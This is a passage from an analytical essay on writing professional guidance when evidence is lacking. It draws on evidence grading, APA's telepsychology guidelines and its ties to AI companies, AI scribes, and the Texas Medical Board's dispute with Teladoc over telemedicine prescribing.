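Guideline writers have formal methods for weighing such material. Older systems rank evidence mainly by study design. The American cardiology societies use three levels, described in *Levels of Evidence Supporting American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association* (Fanaroff, Califf and colleagues, 2019). Level A means several randomised trials or a single large one. Level B means one randomised trial or observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without assigning treatments. Level C means expert opinion only.

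Under GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation), the most widely used system, a panel rates how certain the evidence is and then separately decides how strong its recommendation should be. When deciding the strength, the panel also considers factors such as an option's acceptability, its effect on health equity and the resources it needs, according to *Evidence to decision and making recommendations* from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC).

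GRADE treats expertise as a way of interpreting evidence and does not recognise expert opinion as a separate kind of evidence. That is reasonable unless a panel has hardly any evidence to interpret. *The Semmelweis Framework* (Nagavci, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports that 66 per cent of guideline organisations use expert opinion to make recommendations, mainly when evidence is lacking. Among organisations that use GRADE, the figure is still 42 per cent. If a panel does not label expert opinion as such, readers may mistake it for weak research evidence.

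Panels can also issue a "good practice statement", which needs no formal review of the evidence. The GRADE group updated its criteria for these in 2026. According to IR Sant Pau's *New Criteria Established to Distinguish Good Practice Statements and Evidence-Based Recommendations*, a statement may rest on ethics and human rights, widely accepted essential practice, or evidence so well established that reviewing it again would be pointless. This exemption is open to abuse, and *GRADE Good Practice Statements* describes panels that find the direct evidence too weak for the strong recommendation they want and issue a good practice statement instead.

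Much guidance on new technology can honestly claim this exemption. A rule that psychologists must obtain consent before software records a session rests on the client's right to decide, and no trial could refute it. A rule against recommending chatbots to people with psychosis is different, because it depends on a prediction about how chatbots will affect them. The prediction may be sound, and a committee may be right to act on it before any trial. But the committee should present the rule as a judgement about risk and say what evidence would change its mind.

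Experts can supply evidence as well as opinions. Schünemann, a guideline methodologist, describes a panel that had little research to use on a rare and dangerous clotting disorder. The panel asked experts how many patients they had seen and how large an effect each treatment seemed to have. It collected the answers on a structured form and combined them, so that other members could examine them much as they would a series of case reports. A committee on AI could do the same at little cost, asking clinicians how many of their patients use chatbots and what happened to each. This would provide the patient counts missing from APA's survey release, although memory and selection would still distort them.

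*What does expert opinion in guidelines mean* examined 2,390 recommendations. Panels had labelled 907 of them as expert opinion, and for 91 per cent of those they gave no reason for the label. Most often, the panels had extrapolated these recommendations from research on a different question. None of the 907 explicitly rested on the panel's clinical experience alone.

Nagavci and colleagues want panels to replace the label "expert opinion" with four classes. Class I recommendations are based on direct comparative evidence, and Class II on comparative evidence from a different population, treatment or setting. Class III recommendations are based on studies without a comparison group, and Class IV on case reports, reasoning about mechanisms and the panel's own judgement. Most of the 2013 advice on video therapy that drew on research into face-to-face treatment would probably have been Class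 II, and much advice on chatbots would now be Class IV. The classes are largely untested. Reviewers applied them to 30 published recommendations while revising the scheme, but did not calculate how often they agreed with each other.

### A baseline from cardiology

Like standards for new technology, guidelines in mature fields often lack the strongest evidence. Cardiology has had large trials for decades, and its guidelines are among the most cited in medicine. Fanaroff and colleagues counted 2,930 recommendations in 26 American cardiology guidelines current in early 2019. Only 8.5 per cent had level A evidence, the highest grade, while 50.0 per cent had level B and 41.5 per cent rested on expert opinion alone. Even among the strongest recommendations, which state what physicians should do, only 14.2 per cent had level A evidence.

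The researchers could compare 16 of the guidelines with an earlier edition, and in these the median level A share fell from 11.7 to 9.0 per cent. The evidence did improve at the lower levels, where the median share resting on expert opinion fell from 51.9 to 36.7 per cent as level B evidence replaced it.

A newer count, *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* (Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025), produced similar results. It covered 76 American and European guidelines published between 2013 and 2024. Level A evidence supported 14.1 per cent of recommendations, and 46.0 per cent rested on expert opinion alone. In the 2024 guidelines, the level A share was 16.2 per cent. Expert opinion alone supported 34.9 per cent of American recommendations and 50.8 per cent of European ones.

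The strength of the evidence behind a recommendation varies greatly with its subject. Fanaroff, Fudim and colleagues (2020), in *Levels of evidence supporting drug, device, and other recommendations*, found level A evidence for 14.7 per cent of American recommendations on drugs, but for only 5.5 per cent on devices and 5.0 per cent on health services, care delivery or policy. Professional guidance on telehealth or AI most resembles the last group. A company usually needs trials to sell a drug, whereas a clinic can change how it delivers care without them. But commercial incentives cannot fully explain the differences, because recommendations on lifestyle and counselling had the highest share, 25.9 per cent, and companies have little to sell there.

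A committee that demanded level A evidence before advising on AI would therefore be setting a standard that more than eight in ten cardiology recommendations fail to meet. Cardiologists can at least see the level of evidence beside each recommendation. The competence guideline that opens APA's 2024 telepsychology document has a rationale and advice on how to apply it, but no grade, so psychologists cannot easily tell how much of the advice rests on studies and how much on the working group's judgement.

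### APA and the AI companies

When APA revised its telepsychology guidelines, it declared that the developers "did not receive external financial support". APA paid for their meetings, literature review and drafting from its budget for boards and committees. The declaration covers only the guidelines, and APA itself already had commercial backers. APA's *Corporate Supporters* describes companies that advertise with the association and support its annual convention, including an agency that sells liability insurance to psychologists. Keeping such money out of a guideline's budget removes the most direct form of influence, but the association still has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

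In 2026 APA formed closer ties with companies whose products it also gives advice about. OpenAI announced a joint programme with APA on 6 August in *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026), after the two organisations hosted a meeting earlier that year. They plan to produce resources for families, as well as resources to help clinicians and school psychologists promote healthy use, recognise overreliance and intervene when use becomes unhealthy. They will also bring together teenagers, families and practitioners to discuss how young people use AI.

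APA has also named Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as "Founding Supporters" of its Center for Behavioral Science and AI, in a banner on its website that appears, for instance, above *Editorial Fellow*, a profile of a journal editor in training. "Supporters" normally means donors, but the banner gives no amounts. OpenAI's announcement of the youth programme also does not mention money or who has the final say over what the programme publishes. A psychologist reading either would not learn whether a company could see, delay or change a text before publication.

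The case for partnership is that it could give APA the influence over design that professional bodies otherwise lack. Wright (2025), testifying for APA before a House subcommittee, argued that an understanding of human cognition and behaviour must be central to how AI is deployed in health care. Evans similarly described the OpenAI programme's purpose as making sure "that knowledge reaches the people building these systems". If Collingridge was right that a technology is easiest to change early, a year spent influencing design could protect more people than a guideline that only psychologists read.

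If APA had refused, the companies would still have had advisers. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council* reports that OpenAI has an eight-member council on well-being, drawn largely from universities and hospitals. OpenAI says it works with more than 260 mental health experts. Unlike individual consultants, APA can at least claim to represent a profession.

Access to data is the weaker part of the case so far. In its announcement, OpenAI promises resources, meetings and practical guidance, but it does not promise to give APA or independent researchers any records of how young people use ChatGPT. Without those records, APA would contribute its knowledge and name but still lack the evidence it needs most.

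Matias and Epps argue for keeping a distance from company funding. They were responding to OpenAI's offer in December 2025 of up to $2 million for research on AI safety and well-being, and they call the practice "grantwashing". In their account, a company funds studies too small to settle anything and withholds the data that would make them informative. The inconclusive results then make the science look more doubtful while the company contests its liability. Individual grants ranged from $5,000 to $100,000, so the largest was less than a sixth of the median federal grant. The whole $2 million would have paid for about three grants of that median size.

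Company funding can damage research even when nobody falsifies a result. Matias and Epps found in their own research that grieving families who blame a technology company for a death refuse to talk to scientists who take that company's money. Funded researchers therefore lose some of the most important witnesses before the study begins, and may later have their integrity questioned when giving expert testimony. A professional body has more to lose than a single scientist, because it may have to warn the public about a funder's product.

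Parts of the argument are overstated. The two scientists write that underfunded studies "inevitably" produce inconclusive results, but $100,000 would probably cover a good audit of the kind Prinstein proposed. They also acknowledge that they do not know whether OpenAI intends to confuse the science. Their complaint about data is stronger, because it would still apply if the grants were ten times larger.

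Answering the senators for APA, Prinstein called for research by scientists "free from conflicts of interest" and saw an inherent conflict in research that technology companies fund and control. APA could reply that company support for its centre is consistent with this position as long as the companies control nothing. That may be true, but APA would have to publish the terms of the support to make the reply convincing.

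Prinstein also backs an alternative, the AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition, which began in February 2026 with support from him and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, where he is a professor. According to Fairplay (2026), a non-profit that campaigns against marketing to children, the other backers are Fairplay itself, the Center for Humane Technology and the Human Change Foundation. No AI company is on the list. The coalition, founded by Zak Stein, aims to document risks, inform design and policy, and help clinicians recognise and treat conditions related to AI. In October 2026 it held a conference in Chapel Hill to set a shared research agenda. The coalition's announcement, *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026), uses the name AI Psychological Research Coalition, which drops the word "Harms".

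The coalition is independent of the companies, but it is not neutral. Fairplay was already campaigning for laws on chatbots, and its attorney said at the launch that chatbots and AI toys had "already caused serious harm". The coalition also invites adults to submit accounts of significant changes in behaviour, mood or relationships after prolonged use of AI. These accounts may reveal kinds of harm nobody had thought to look for. But people whose lives did not change have no reason to write in, so the collection cannot show how common any harm is. A drafting committee should treat the collection much like a board's file of complaints.

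### Safeguards

The most direct remedy for withheld data is a law that compels companies to share it. APA has long endorsed the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, an American bill on independent research into social media, and in September 2025 Senator Chris Coons was developing similar legislation for AI. Prinstein said researchers would need AI companies to provide anonymised conversations, access to models and their training data, and a way to link a person's use of AI to their later health, with that person's consent. Only the linked data could show what happened to users after their conversations. These data would also be the hardest to collect, and people who consent may differ from those who refuse.

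Such laws have barely been tested on chatbots. According to Matias and Epps, European regulators were still deciding in December 2025 whether the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, would require OpenAI to give researchers access to its records. They add that the company could do so without waiting.

Disclosure is cheaper and a professional body can adopt it immediately, but readers learn only that a conflict exists, not how much it changed the text. Recusal goes further by having a member with a conflict leave the discussion or not vote. The 2024 telepsychology group followed APA's policy on conflicts of interest. Such a policy can deal with a member who consults for a software company, but not with the association's own conflict, because every committee member works under APA and APA cannot recuse itself from its own guideline. APA could ask an outside group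 to review the evidence, or pay for the guideline entirely from members' dues.

It is unclear how well these measures protect a guideline. AGREE II, the standard instrument for appraising guidelines, has a section on editorial independence, but Gomes and colleagues scored only the section on rigour. The cardiology guidelines averaged 29 points out of 56, with external review among the weakest items. These results give reason to doubt that societies routinely let outsiders check their work, but they do not measure whether money influenced the recommendations.

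Pooled funding is meant to break the link between a company and the researcher it pays. Matias and Epps take up a proposal by Alondra Nelson based on the Human Genome Project, which set aside 3 to 5 per cent of its annual research budget for independent work on ethical, legal and social questions. They want AI companies to commit the same share of their research budgets to independent safety science. They say the genome programme kept up with emerging risks only when its projects were free to challenge the genomics establishment. A large fund would therefore achieve little if the companies chose the research questions.

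APA's centre has four corporate supporters, so it could survive losing any one of them. But all four sell generative AI and share an interest in how psychologists describe its risks. A true pool would have someone else distribute the money. The materials APA and OpenAI are planning for clinicians will be an early test, because they will advise psychologists on when a young person relies too much on products like OpenAI's. APA could state on the first page who paid for the materials, who saw the drafts and who had the final say.

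## Writing duties when outcomes are unknown: telepsychology in 2013

After gathering what evidence it can, a committee must still tell practitioners what to do. The *Guidelines for the Practice of Telepsychology*, which APA's Council adopted on 31 July 2013, are a useful example because researchers have since run enough trials of video therapy to test several of the drafters' assumptions.

### The task force

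Ten psychologists wrote the guidelines in meetings and conference calls during 2011 and 2012. Four seats went to APA, four to the licensing boards' federation, ASPPB, two to the APA Insurance Trust, and none to clients or engineers, so no organisation had a majority.

Each sponsor had its own interest in the guidelines. APA's members were already treating clients remotely, and the drafters said guidelines were timely partly because Medicare and private industry were increasingly paying for telehealth. The insurer would have to pay if remote sessions led to lawsuits. The boards worried about psychologists they had never licensed reaching clients in their states. In draft papers for its own scheme, ASPPB (2013) wrote that regulators put public protection first, whereas practising psychologists may also think about "the ease of conducting their own private practice".

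The E.Passport was a planned certificate that would let a psychologist licensed in one state treat clients remotely in others. Applicants would have to attest that they would "be held to" the joint guidelines, and anyone who broke the contract would lose the certificate. One of the three sponsors was therefore planning to make the advisory guidelines binding by contract before APA had adopted them.

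ASPPB also drafted twelve principles of its own, worded with "shall" and "must". One requires psychologists to verify the client's identity at the start of every contact, which the joint guidelines do not require for ordinary therapy sessions. The boards' representatives probably found it easier to accept soft wording in the joint text because they could put mandatory rules in ASPPB's principles. In an April 2013 draft of the joint text, psychologists were to make "reasonable effort to obtain and document written informed consent". By July this had softened to "strive to obtain and document informed consent", and the word "written" appeared only in the explanatory text.

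### The drafting techniques

The eight guidelines cover competence, standards of care, informed consent, confidentiality, data security, data disposal, psychological testing and practice across borders, and almost none of them depend on whether remote therapy works.

The drafters mainly carried existing duties over to the new medium. APA says psychologists who work remotely "apply the same ethical and professional standards" as they would in person. These duties need no new research because their justification never depended on the medium. But this approach is safe only if the drafters also look for what the medium changes. Much of the text deals with the two changes the task force settled on: psychologists need to understand the technology, and clients need to understand the added risks to confidentiality.

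The drafters could not specify a course or a number of training hours, because "generally recognized standards for preparatory training do not yet exist". Instead, they asked psychologists to keep assessing their own competence, with help from reading, training and colleagues. This leaves the judgement to individual psychologists, who know their clients better than the committee does but usually know the research less well. Self-assessment can also fail, because someone who does not understand encryption may not realise how much there is to learn.

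Psychologists should tell clients about technologies "that have no evidence of effectiveness", which leaves clients to weigh some of the uncertainty themselves. Disclosure is most useful to a client who has an alternative. Someone who lives hours from the nearest psychologist may learn that nobody has tested therapy by text message and still have no other option.

Psychologists should also "document their consideration and choices" about the technology. This takes little effort at the time, but it gives a licensing board a record to inspect later.

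The most concrete duties concern emergencies. A psychologist usually knows the hospitals near the office but may not know those near a remote client, who may live in another state. The drafters therefore asked psychologists to find out about emergency services near the client at the outset and to provide "clear written instructions as to what to do in an emergency". If crises keep recurring, the psychologist should refer the client to local care or begin meeting in person. The drafters did not need a trial to justify these duties, because the problem follows from the distance.

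The drafters excluded no diagnosis and left psychologists to judge case by case whether telepsychology suits a client. The psychologist considers the client's mental stability, substance use, treatment history, surroundings and skill with technology, and repeats the assessment as treatment goes on. The client's preference counts but "may not be solely determinative". Psychologists "may consider" an initial meeting in person.

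The guideline on testing is more specific, probably because psychologists already knew what could spoil a test, such as a client having a phone within reach or somebody coaching them off camera. The drafters suggested placing a trained assistant with the client and asked psychologists to state in their reports that they gave the test remotely.

### What the missing-evidence clause permits

In their boldest passage, which follows the advice on disclosure, the drafters wrote that when a type of practice is new, a lack of evidence "does not necessarily indicate that a service is ineffective" and by itself "may not be grounds to deny providing the service".

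The first statement is logically sound when nobody has looked for evidence. It would be much less sound if several good trials had found no benefit, because the lack of evidence would then be informative. The drafters mostly avoided this problem by limiting the statement to new areas of practice, but they did not say when an area stops being new. The second statement is ambiguous. "May not be grounds" could mean that psychologists must not refuse a service for lack of evidence, or only that the lack might not justify a refusal. The weaker reading is more plausible in an advisory text, and it leaves psychologists free to refuse.

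In practice, a psychologist may offer an untested service after telling the client that it is untested and recording the reasons for choosing it. APA's definition of telepsychology includes telephone calls, email, text messages, self-help websites and social media as well as video, so the same clause covers media with very different amounts of research behind them. The clause does not require more evidence when the client is more seriously ill.

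The defence of this rule is that forbidding remote services until trials had vindicated them would have been worse, because it would have left some people with no psychologist and given researchers less practice to study. This is persuasive where the client has no better option. But the drafters put the availability of comparable in-person care in a different guideline, as something an assessment "may" include. A tighter clause would have required psychologists to have a stronger reason for choosing a medium over an office visit when the evidence for that medium was weaker.

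### What the trials found

The drafters had some evidence on video therapy. *Videoconferencing psychotherapy* (2012) had reviewed 65 studies and found outcomes similar to those of face-to-face therapy, though it called for more large trials. Doubts remained about whether a therapist and client could form a good relationship without nonverbal cues, and *The therapeutic relationship in e-therapy for mental health* (2012) still treated the question as unanswered. The trials were often tiny. In *Comparing In-Person to Videoconference-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, Stubbings, Rees and colleagues (2013) randomised 26 clients, enough to detect only a very large difference, and all the clients saw the same therapist.

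Six days after APA's vote, *Synchronous telehealth technologies in psychotherapy for depression* (2013) combined 14 studies of live remote therapy and found no significant difference from the alternatives. Two later analyses compared video directly with in-person therapy for a range of conditions. *Live psychotherapy by video versus in-person* (Fernandez, Woldgabreal and colleagues, 2021) had broad inclusion criteria. *Comparing Video-Based and Face-to-Face Psychotherapy* (Meyer-Keirath, Wallis and colleagues, 2026) included only randomised trials in which adults received at least 500 minutes of individual therapy. At least nine of its twelve trials were published after the 2013 guidelines.

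All three analyses report the difference in standard deviations, as Hedges' g. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. Positive numbers here favour remote therapy.

| Analysis | Studies | Difference (95% confidence interval) | Largely or wholly left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Synchronous telehealth technologies in psychotherapy for depression* | 14 | 0.14 (−0.03 to 0.30) | Problems other than depression |
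| Fernandez and colleagues | 36 | 0.01 (−0.23 to 0.26) | Studies not published in English; no diagnosis, though anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) were the most common |
| Meyer-Keirath and colleagues | 12 | −0.09 (−0.52 to 0.33) | Under-18s, groups, people in crisis, and most therapies other than cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) |

The averages are close to zero, but that does not make the two formats equivalent. Souza, Jansen and da Silva (2026) point out in *Supporting Video-Based Psychotherapy While Asking Who Benefits and Who Remains in Treatment* that to show equivalence, researchers must justify a margin, the largest difference they would accept, and show that the whole interval falls within it. If the margin is 0.2, the intervals from the 2021 and 2026 analyses both extend past it in both directions. The 2026 interval includes a moderate disadvantage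 for video. The interval reported by Fernandez and colleagues does not support their conclusion that therapy is "no less efficacious" by video.

The researchers also found that clients who had video therapy improved by 0.99 standard deviations between the start and end of treatment, or 0.54 after a correction for studies that may have gone unpublished. Some of those clients would have improved anyway, so these figures don't isolate the therapy's effect. The clients' advantage over people on a waiting list was 0.77 standard deviations. The researchers call this difference significant, but the interval they report, −0.05 to 1.60, includes zero.

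The evidence for video is stronger for particular treatments. *Review of the current empirical literature on using videoconferencing to deliver individual psychotherapies* reports that several trials found CBT for PTSD and depression non-inferior by video, meaning that they ruled out an unacceptably large disadvantage. A Japanese trial also found video non-inferior on a general measure of mental health, but it enrolled only patients stable enough for video care.

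Meyer-Keirath and colleagues calculated that the true difference in a new setting could lie anywhere between −1.65 and 1.46, and they rated the certainty of the evidence as low. Much of this spread comes from one Iranian trial of short-term dynamic psychotherapy for medically unexplained pain, in which clients improved in person but not by video. Without that trial, the average moves to 0.03, and the share of variation that lies between studies falls from 66 to 11 per cent. The trial's researchers attributed their result to the lack of direct eye contact. They may be right, but the therapy, the complaint and the country all differed from those in most of the other trials, so the cause remains uncertain.

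The gaps in the evidence matter as much to a drafter as the averages. Eleven of the twelve trials in the 2026 analysis tested CBT, and six enrolled people with PTSD, many of them American veterans. The longest treatment lasted about 22 hours, so the trials provide little evidence about therapy that goes on for years. Researchers have hardly studied video therapy for severe and complex problems. Souza and colleagues add that symptom scores at the end of treatment do not show how many people in each group never started or dropped out.

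### Which duties held up

These trials tested video therapy, not APA's guidelines, so they can support a duty only indirectly. They support case-by-case judgment fairly well. A precautionary ban on remote treatment of traumatised clients would have blocked the use that now has some of the best evidence. Blanket approval would have been no better, because little is known about the groups missing from the trials.

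The emergency duties also seem sound. Eight years later, the California Board of Psychology wrote a binding rule requiring licensees to consider whether the client could reach local emergency care. The rule is evidence that a regulator still thought emergency planning worthwhile, but not that clients benefited from it. The drafters were also right that the profession would find a way to license remote practice across state borders. Under the Psychology Interjurisdictional Compact Commission's *PSYPACT Rules Book*, the commission's rules now have the force of statutory law in member states.

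Other advice has become unnecessary. The drafters suggested that an assessment might explain why remote services were "equivalent or preferable" to in-person ones, which now needs little explanation for CBT for depression or PTSD. The details of equipment and billing are the most dated, since few psychologists now need advice about texting fees, overage charges on data plans or the routine disposal of cookies. The duty to disclose missing evidence, however, needed no amendment as trials accumulated, because it applies only while the evidence is missing.

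The drafters did not consider that a whole profession might go online at once. They pictured a psychologist who decides to offer remote services, trains for it and can bring a struggling client back to the office. The pandemic removed that fallback. Mucic, Shore and Hilty (2023) report in *The World Psychiatric Association Telepsychiatry Global Guidelines* that the vast majority of mental health professionals had little or no experience of remote care before the pandemic.

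The 2013 telepsychology guidelines recognise the risk from technology companies but do little to address it. They list "tailored marketing derived from email communications" as a threat to clients' data and say psychologists should analyse the risks to their own practice, but they don't suggest any questions to ask a vendor. Ten years later, Mucic and colleagues still saw clinicians using platforms such as Skype and WhatsApp that might breach privacy rules in some countries.

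### The vagueness objection

The guidelines repeatedly use the phrases "strive", "make reasonable effort" and "are encouraged to", which are so loose that a psychologist who has read a single article about encryption could claim to have complied. In *Vague Standards, Guidelines, Laws Create Telepsychology Risks*, Maheu argues that vague standards put practitioners at a disadvantage before "an equally vague or outdated licensing board or jury". Practitioners cannot tell beforehand what will satisfy the board, and the board may not know either. Maheu's diagnosis could still be right, but she has an interest in it because she trains psychologists in online practice and recommends formal training as the remedy.

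The American Telemedicine Association's *Practice Guidelines for Video-Based Online Mental Health Services*, published in May 2013, allows a partial test of the usual reply that specific rules would have been mistaken. Its work group included engineers, company executives and Maheu herself. The document separates what professionals "shall" do wherever feasible from what they "should" or "may" do. It recommends a connection of at least 384 kilobits per second in each direction, a picture of at least 640 by 360 pixels, and mobile devices that lock after no more than 15 minutes without use.

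The reply is right about numbers like these. An ordinary phone now far exceeds the picture standard, so that standard screens out very little. The minimum connection speed could have done harm if a board had enforced it, because the clients with the slowest connections are often the rural ones who most need remote care.

But the same document has specific rules that have not become outdated. It requires the professional to establish where the patient is before each session and to have the telephone numbers of local emergency services ready. APA asked psychologists to look into emergency resources only when services began, so a client who later joined from a relative's house in another town could have an emergency plan for the wrong place. The task force could have written the stricter rule in 2013 without knowing anything more about outcomes. Professional bodies have good reason to avoid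 precise rules about equipment when they might be wrong, but they should still be specific about conduct whose purpose is already clear.

Precise rules about who may receive a service risk cutting off clients. The California Board of Psychology's draft rule tied some remote services to clients' residency in the state. Psychologists objected that this would cut off students who went home for the summer and athletes who travelled to games. A coordinator at Santa Rosa Junior College warned that unclear wording on trainees could end almost all therapy for its students. The board's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2021) records that it dropped the residency wording and made clear that supervised trainees could take part. The board did not change the broader conditions on consent and data security.

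The California Board of Psychology also deleted a clause under which any breach "constitutes unprofessional conduct", because it could already discipline licensees for breaking its rules. Vague wording does not prevent discipline, but it does make a breach harder to prove. California addressed this by requiring licensees to consider "at least" a list of factors before deciding that telehealth is appropriate for a client. The board may never be able to show that the decision was wrong, but it can look for notes on the client's location and symptoms, and their absence is some evidence that the licensee did not consider them. The Tennessee Board of Examiners in Psychology instead tells licensees that they "should recognize" that telepsychology does not suit every patient, and it is hard to see how anyone would prove that a licensee had failed to recognise this.

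More evidence does not by itself make guidelines more specific. In 2023 Mucic and colleagues listed "lack of specificity" among the limitations of the World Psychiatric Association's guidelines, and thought a clearer division between "should" and "shall" was still missing.

### One clause rewritten for an AI scribe

An AI scribe is software that listens to a session and drafts the clinical note. For a technology like this, the 2013 clause on missing evidence might read:

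> Before using an AI scribe, psychologists tell the client that software will listen and draft the note, who will hold the recording, and whether anyone has tested the product's accuracy on similar sessions. A lack of tests is a reason to check every draft before signing it, though it does not show that the drafts are inaccurate. Psychologists record why they chose the product and offer the same care to clients who decline it.

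The analogy holds for consent and confidentiality, because the client has the same right to know who else receives the conversation, whether that is a video company or the maker of a scribe. The clause's reasoning also applies, since an untested scribe may be accurate.

The comparison between telepsychology and scribes is weaker on the reasons for tolerating missing evidence. Video could bring a psychologist to someone who would otherwise have had none, whereas a scribe mainly saves the psychologist time while the client takes on most of the privacy risk. Clients may benefit indirectly if their psychologist is less tired or can see more people, but that possibility justifies studying scribes, not presuming in their favour. The rewritten clause therefore adds a right for clients to decline a scribe without losing care.

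Errors are also harder to notice with a scribe than on a video call. When a call freezes, both people know at once, but a scribe can leave out a remark about suicide, or attribute to the client something the psychologist said, and still produce a fluent note. Because the software keeps changing, a disclosure that was accurate in January could be false by June.

The analogy fails for record keeping. In 2013 the drafters could rely on the clinical note being the psychologist's own account, which a board might later use to check whether the psychologist had considered suitability or emergencies. Scribe software drafts that account for the psychologist. If it inserts a line about a discussion of emergency contacts that never took place, and the psychologist signs the note without noticing, the file will contain false evidence of that discussion.

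## Setting hard limits early: telemedicine and the in-person visit

The 2013 telepsychology guidelines left each psychologist to judge whether a client needed to come to the office. Some medical boards instead required a physical examination before a doctor could prescribe. Such a rule is easy to understand and enforce, but if a board has misjudged the technology, the rule also prevents the practice that might have revealed the mistake. The Texas Medical Board spent years in court over a rule of this kind, while the federation it belongs to gradually loosened its own advice.

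### Three versions of one model policy

The Federation of State Medical Boards wrote its 2002 guidelines with websites and email in mind. It replaced them with a telemedicine policy in 2014 and rewrote that policy in 2022. Small changes in wording had large consequences for patients seeking treatment from an unfamiliar doctor.

| Subject | 2002 | 2014 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of telemedicine | None | Medicine practised at a distance through "electronic communications, information technology or other means" | The same |
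| Telephone calls | Not mentioned | "Generally, telemedicine is not an audio-only, telephone conversation" | "May include audio-only communications" if the patient cannot or will not use video, or if a call meets the standard of care |
| Evaluation before treatment | "History and physical evaluation adequate to establish diagnoses" | "Medical evaluation and collection of relevant clinical history" | The same, with images, video or other means as needed if an office visit "would have required physical examination" |
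| Unacceptable as the sole basis for treatment | "An online questionnaire or consultation" | "An online questionnaire" | "Static online questionnaires", or any that miss necessary information |
| Start of the doctor-patient relationship | When both agree to treatment, "whether or not there has been a personal encounter" | "May be established using telemedicine technologies provided the standard of care is met" | By live or delayed communication, "without any requirement of a prior in-person meeting" |
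| Where the doctor needs a licence | "In all jurisdictions where patients reside" | "Where the patient is located" | The same, with listed exceptions |

The 2002 guidelines allowed a doctor-patient relationship to begin without a meeting but required a physical evaluation before any treatment. For most new patients this probably meant an office visit. In 2014 the FSMB removed the word "physical" from the evaluation requirement and the words "or consultation" from the list of unacceptable grounds for treatment. These deletions let a doctor treat a new patient entirely at a distance.

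In 2014 the FSMB also began to distinguish video from the telephone. *Federation of State Medical Boards Passes Model Telemedicine Policy* (Stewart, 2014) reports that the American Telemedicine Association proposed amendments, but the federation's delegates adopted the policy without any. The association objected that the policy did "not appear to reflect current regular uses of telemedicine" (quoted in Health Capital Consultants, *Telemedicine Guidelines Adopted by State Medical Boards*). Lathrop GPM's *Telemedicine Standards Approved by the Leading Organization of State Medical Boards* records that insurers, providers and patient advocates warned that the policy's definition of telemedicine could cut off patients who relied on telephones, email or text messages. By contrast, American Well, whose main product was video visits, welcomed the policy.

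The definition could also affect doctors' payment and insurance. A law firm noted on JD Supra that health insurers might consult state definitions when deciding what to pay for, and that liability insurers might adjust their coverage to match. A doctor could therefore lose payment for telephone consultations that no board had forbidden.

In 2022 the FSMB paid more attention to what the doctor needs to find out. A doctor must see a rash, in a picture or on video, but may need only a call to adjust a familiar medicine. The federation cited 2019 figures showing that 25 million Americans lacked internet access and 14 million people had no device that could show or share video. Among adults aged 65 or older, 18 per cent had no internet at home. A rule against telephone calls would have forced many of them to travel or go without care. The American Telemedicine Association, whose amendments had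 failed in 2014, had an executive on the 2022 workgroup.

The rule on licences changed less. Suppose a patient from Ohio falls ill on holiday in Florida and calls their family doctor. The 2002 wording required the doctor to be licensed in Ohio, where the patient lives, but the 2014 wording required a Florida licence. In 2022 the FSMB kept the 2014 rule but made exceptions for continuing care of an established patient who is temporarily away, consultations between physicians, screening before complex referrals, follow-up after a patient travels for treatment, and clinical trials. A new complaint generally falls outside these exceptions, so the doctor may still have to send the patient to someone local.

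### The Texas rule

Texas tied its limit to prescribing. Since 2003, physicians there had needed a "proper professional relationship" with a patient before prescribing a "dangerous drug", a category that includes ordinary antibiotics. They had to reach a diagnosis through acceptable practices "such as" taking a history and performing a physical examination.

Teladoc's business depended on how the board read those two words. Employers paid the company a subscription, and an employee who felt ill could request a consultation at any hour. A physician licensed in Texas read the medical history the employee had supplied, called the employee, and sometimes prescribed medication. Teladoc said its physicians did not prescribe federally controlled drugs such as narcotics. By 2015 it had about 11 million patients, including 2.4 million in Texas, according to Insurance Journal (2015).

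In 2010 the medical board restricted telemedicine to technology that let the doctor see and hear the patient in real time. The patient generally had to be at an "established medical site" with a licensed health care provider present, and a private home did not qualify. Teladoc's complaint says the company responded by withdrawing video consultations in Texas, which would have left its patients there with only the telephone, even though the rule favoured video.

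The board wrote to Teladoc in June 2011 that the 2003 rule required a face-to-face examination before a prescription. Teladoc alleged that Texas physicians had prompted the letter by complaining about competition. Teladoc sued in state court, and in December 2014 an appeals court held that the board had in effect replaced "such as" with "including", amending the rule without following the procedure for amendments. In January 2015 the board issued an emergency rule requiring the examination. A state court blocked this too, finding no "imminent peril" to public health.

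On 10 April 2015, after a full rulemaking, the Texas Medical Board voted to require a face-to-face visit or in-person evaluation before a physician prescribed to a new patient. Teladoc and two of its physicians sued, arguing that the rule restrained competition. On 29 May, five days before the rule was to take effect, Judge Robert Pitman of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas blocked it in *Teladoc, Inc. v. Texas Medical Board* (2015).

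### The board's evidence

The judge had to weigh the rule's effect on competition against the improvement in care that the board expected. Teladoc's evidence on competition was that a consultation typically cost $40, compared with averages of $145 for an office visit and $1,957 for an emergency department visit, and that about half of its patients had no regular physician.

Both sides began the argument about quality with individual cases, which can't show how often telephone doctors are right. One physician described a Teladoc patient who received antibiotic drops for ear pain before a later examination found a sinus infection. Teladoc presented a patient whose telephone doctor had recognised the early stages of a heart attack and sent the patient to hospital.

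To justify its rule, the board also cited a study of a large public employer in California, stating that the researchers had found that telephone consultations could lead to misdiagnosis and more follow-up care. Ateev Mehrotra, one of the study's two researchers, told the court that the board had presented hypotheses from the introduction as findings. For the three leading conditions that Teladoc treated, 6 per cent of its calls led to follow-up care, compared with 13 per cent of office visits and 20 per cent of emergency visits.

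Those figures are weaker evidence for Teladoc than they look, because people who choose a telephone call may have simpler complaints, and a patient whose diagnosis was missed may not seek more care straight away. Mehrotra claimed only that the data did not support the hypothesis that Teladoc misdiagnosed or mismanaged more patients. But the board was the party seeking to forbid the service, and it had relied on a study whose results went against its case.

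Two comparisons also weakened the board's case. Texas allowed on-call doctors to treat a colleague's patients by telephone without having met them. The board replied that such doctors share a practice and can see the patients' records, but one physician testified that he had worked on call without access to electronic records. Teladoc also submitted expert testimony that doctors who had examined their patients in person often prescribed antibiotics improperly.

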